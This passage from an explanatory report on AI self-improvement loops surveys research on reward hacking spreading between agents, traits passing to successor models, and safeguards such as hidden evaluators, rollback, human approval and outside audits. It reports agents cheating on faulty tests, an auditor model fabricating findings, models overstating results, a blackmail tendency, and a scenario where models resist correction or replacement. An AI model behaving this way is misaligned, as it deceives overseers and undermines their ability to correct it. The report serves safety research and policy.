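*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces a framework for measuring such pressures. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier mathematical model, in *Physics of RL*, suggests that this happens because working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, whereas a trick that works in one is useless in the others. In this model, reward-seeking can outcompete such tricks even if it is very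 rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

If this is right, the narrow loops are less likely to produce reward-seeking than the broad training that large laboratories give far more powerful models. But the same process can also spread good traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations, and reported gains on over 80% of their measures.

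### Cheating that passes between agents

Reward hacking can also spread among agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the tests, but agents could report the faulty test and stop. Agents in teams could also read their teammates' earlier code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

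Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. The rows below come from several of them, so small differences mean little:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

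The shared file is much like the database in an evolutionary search. If an evaluator accepts a cheat and gives it a high score, the search will keep showing it to the model. But no honest program could pass Vaid's tests. In most searches, an honest program can still improve the score, so models may be less likely to copy a cheat.

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that later saw one also cheated. A rejected program still shows how the cheat works, so search systems that show a model its failed attempts should probably delete known cheats instead of keeping them with a low score, though Vaid didn't test this.

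Agents could also carry the habit to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. The agents' weights never changed in these experiments, and Vaid leaves open whether training on an accepted cheat would cause lasting misalignment.

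The results varied by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

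### Losing variety

Even when no program games its score, training a model on its own successes tends to narrow the range of approaches it tries. SOAR's programs became more alike over successive rounds, and Si and colleagues' model ended up proposing the same two easy changes almost every time.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies this "strategy collapse" in RL with automatic checks. In simplified form, its equation for how training changes the probability of an answer is

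change in π = η × π × f + noise

Here π is the answer's current probability, η controls the size of each update, and f measures how much the rewards for similar answers support this one. A common approach has two advantages, because its probability is already high and the model produces more similar answers whose rewards support it.

Suppose two approaches work equally well, but the model uses the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. If rewards for one don't affect the other, f is proportional to how often the model uses each approach. With an overall strength of 0.1, the first moves from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.981, and the second from 0.1 to 0.101. Rescaled to add up to 100%, their shares are 90.7% and 9.3%, so the model now uses the second approach less often even though it works just as well.

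Over many turns, the model may stop using the second approach entirely. The search may then get stuck on a later problem that requires it, and a successor trained only on this model's attempts won't learn it either. SOAR's success with programs from five different models suggests fixing this by mixing in attempts from other sources, which makes the loop work better but leaves it less self-contained.

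### Traits that pass to the next model

A successor model can inherit traits that people can't see in its training data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini fine-tuned on the outputs of other models. They examined negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a tendency to blackmail people in a highly contrived test. Filtering examples of bad behaviour out of the training data often worked surprisingly poorly.

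The teacher model that had written the answers was the main cause of date confusion and blackmail. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but leaving the prompts out did not, possibly because the remaining answers still carried the trait and the new teacher's answers counteracted it.

Engels and Nanda also discuss "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up traits from data that seems unrelated to them. This happens when the teacher and student models start from the same initial weights, so it is a particular concern for direct loops, where both are versions of one model. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

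How much a successor can inherit of a model's traits depends on what the loop feeds back. AlphaEvolve's tiling heuristic only sets the sizes of blocks in a calculation, so it can hardly pass on a trait such as a tendency to blackmail. Search records written by a model, such as those in Evolution Fine-Tuning, could carry such traits much more easily. Distilling AlphaEvolve into the next Gemini would have the same problem.

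### Gains that outpace review

AlphaEvolve can run for days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Spending one minute on each of 20,000 programs would take one person about eight working weeks, so people inspect only the best few. That is fine if the company uses only the winning program, but not if it trains a model on the full record, because almost nobody will have read most of the training data.

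The same problem exists on a larger scale. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if AI development accelerates, governments may not recognise new threats, such as AI help with weapons or cyberattacks, in time to prepare defences. Reviewers inside the companies would also have less time for each change as the loop accelerated. Companies could use AI reviewers, but these would need checking too, especially if they come from the same family as the models they review.

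### From reward hacking to loss of control

In November 2026, Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Christiano co-invented training from human feedback, is a former senior US government official for AI, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to 80,000 Hours (2026). The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

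A self-improvement loop could make this worse in several steps. A model that has learned to game its grader does more and more of the work on its successor, including writing the tests the successor must pass. The successor inherits the habit and is more capable, so it finds subtler ways to cheat. People check a shrinking share of the work and rely on other models to check the rest. At some point, the models could have both the ability and a reason to prevent people from correcting or replacing them.

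The evidence for the first step is good, since models clearly learn to exploit graders. The later steps are much less certain. The Olmo result suggests that RL doesn't necessarily produce reward-seeking, and Hacker Opus's bad behaviour was largely limited to graded tasks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also argues that models that seek reward generally don't share a goal, because each cares only about the reward for its own current actions. They would therefore be less likely to conspire, and modest rewards might satisfy many of them. Early on, this makes them easier to defend against than models with hidden long-term plans. But Redwood Research expects an enormous risk of losing control once such models far surpass people.

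Others doubt that events will move so quickly. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* treats superintelligence within months or a couple of years of automated research as a real possibility, but considers it most likely that the outcome will fall between that and a much slower one. According to *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people can stay in control by using aligned AI to monitor and contain other AI, but that current efforts are not enough.

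The published evolutionary loops give little support to a three-year deadline. They mostly use small models on narrow problems, and people choose the evaluators. Christiano's warning applies more to development at the large laboratories, where models already do much of the work and outsiders can see little of it.

### What each safeguard catches and misses

**Separate evaluators.** A second evaluator that the search never uses can catch programs that exploit the first one. In A-Evolve-Training, the contest score showed that most of the jump in the internal score was not real. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. But two evaluators that share a mistaken assumption will both miss the resulting errors, and a separate evaluator loses its value if people keep choosing the candidates that do best on it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking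 model may do well on a safety test because it has worked out what the test rewards.

AI systems can help with checking, but training them can go wrong in the same way. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes an agent that checks new AlphaEvolve experiments for known types of reward hacking, but it may not catch new ones. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model as an auditor to look for hidden bad behaviour in other models. When they scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or report conclusions it hadn't established. Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, as long as the training also included models with no hidden bad behaviour. With this method, the trained auditor matched a much stronger untrained one overall.

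**Limits on drift.** Developers can subtract a penalty from the reward when a model's outputs differ too much from the original model's. The penalty is usually a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. It can limit harmful changes that nobody has identified, but it also limits useful ones.

The protection may also be weaker than it looks. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes an experiment that increased the reward for certain formatting and trained models with three values of β. A larger β did not slow the initial change in behaviour, and doubling β reduced the final change by only about 27%, while the standard theory predicts 50%. The penalty might therefore do little in a short run. ThetaEvolve used no such penalty. If each turn measures drift from the previous turn's model instead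 of the first one, small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

**Readable artifacts.** Engineers can read a short scheduling function or tiling rule before they use it and catch many mistakes that a test would miss. Reading becomes harder as programs get longer, and nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. Google's user interface for AlphaEvolve encourages visualizations of each candidate's behaviour, which help people judge a program without reading it. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues recorded every change and ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. The record helps people find out what went wrong, usually after the fact.

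Developers who keep the old weights can roll back to them when a new version turns out badly. This works well for sudden, obvious failures, like the model that edited its own weights until it got every mathematics problem wrong. It is less useful for a subtle habit that nobody notices for several turns of the loop. By then, the model may have written training data for its successors, so developers would also have to find and remove the affected data, along with the programs in the database that produced it.

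**Human approval between turns.** People can require their approval before a changed model starts the next search, an idea also raised for models that edit their own weights. A week of review adds little time to a loop that takes months. People can't approve every update in ThetaEvolve, but they could approve the final weights before anyone uses them elsewhere. Epoch AI found that models overstated their own results, so reviewers should see the raw results and rerun some of the experiments instead of relying on the model's summary.

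These safeguards work best together because they fail in different ways. A hidden evaluator might catch a cheat that reviewers overlooked, while reviewers might notice an error in both evaluators. But each one takes time or computing power, and a company racing to finish its next model has a reason to skip it.

### Company reviews and public policy

OpenAI described staged reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company also prepares safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. For a self-improvement loop, the first review matters more, because a model can start helping to build its successor as soon as staff use it, before the release review takes place.

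Outside evaluators now work inside two of the companies. Anthropic has given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions. OpenAI has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. In July, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* had argued that outside assessment of training runs should become standard. Such access can reveal bad habits that the public would never see, but the companies still decide how much evaluators can examine and publish.

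Some company frameworks also set thresholds for self-improvement. The highest threshold in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace, which would fall well short of that threshold. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI has since suggested measuring progress by how well its base models predict text, according to *AI #197*. Measures of speed can detect rapid acceleration, but not a bad habit that passes slowly from one model to the next.

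In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND study from October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. But companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI performs, how much computing goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. Sarma and colleagues propose policies meant to work whether progress is fast or slow.

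They also describe an existing security problem. AI research agents, like trusted employees, have access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who secretly took control of an agent could subtly influence future models, and a loop that trains successors on the agent's work could spread the damage.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise finds that information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. New transparency laws don't focus on this research. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the US think tank IFP recommends that companies publish more of this information and that Congress require transparency about how they manage the risks. IFP also calls for incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards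 and Innovation, which would write guidelines on rapid improvements in AI.

Reports on how much of the loop is automated would help governments anticipate acceleration. To detect inherited habits, evaluators would also need to know which model produced each part of the training data, what score was used to select it, and who checked that score.
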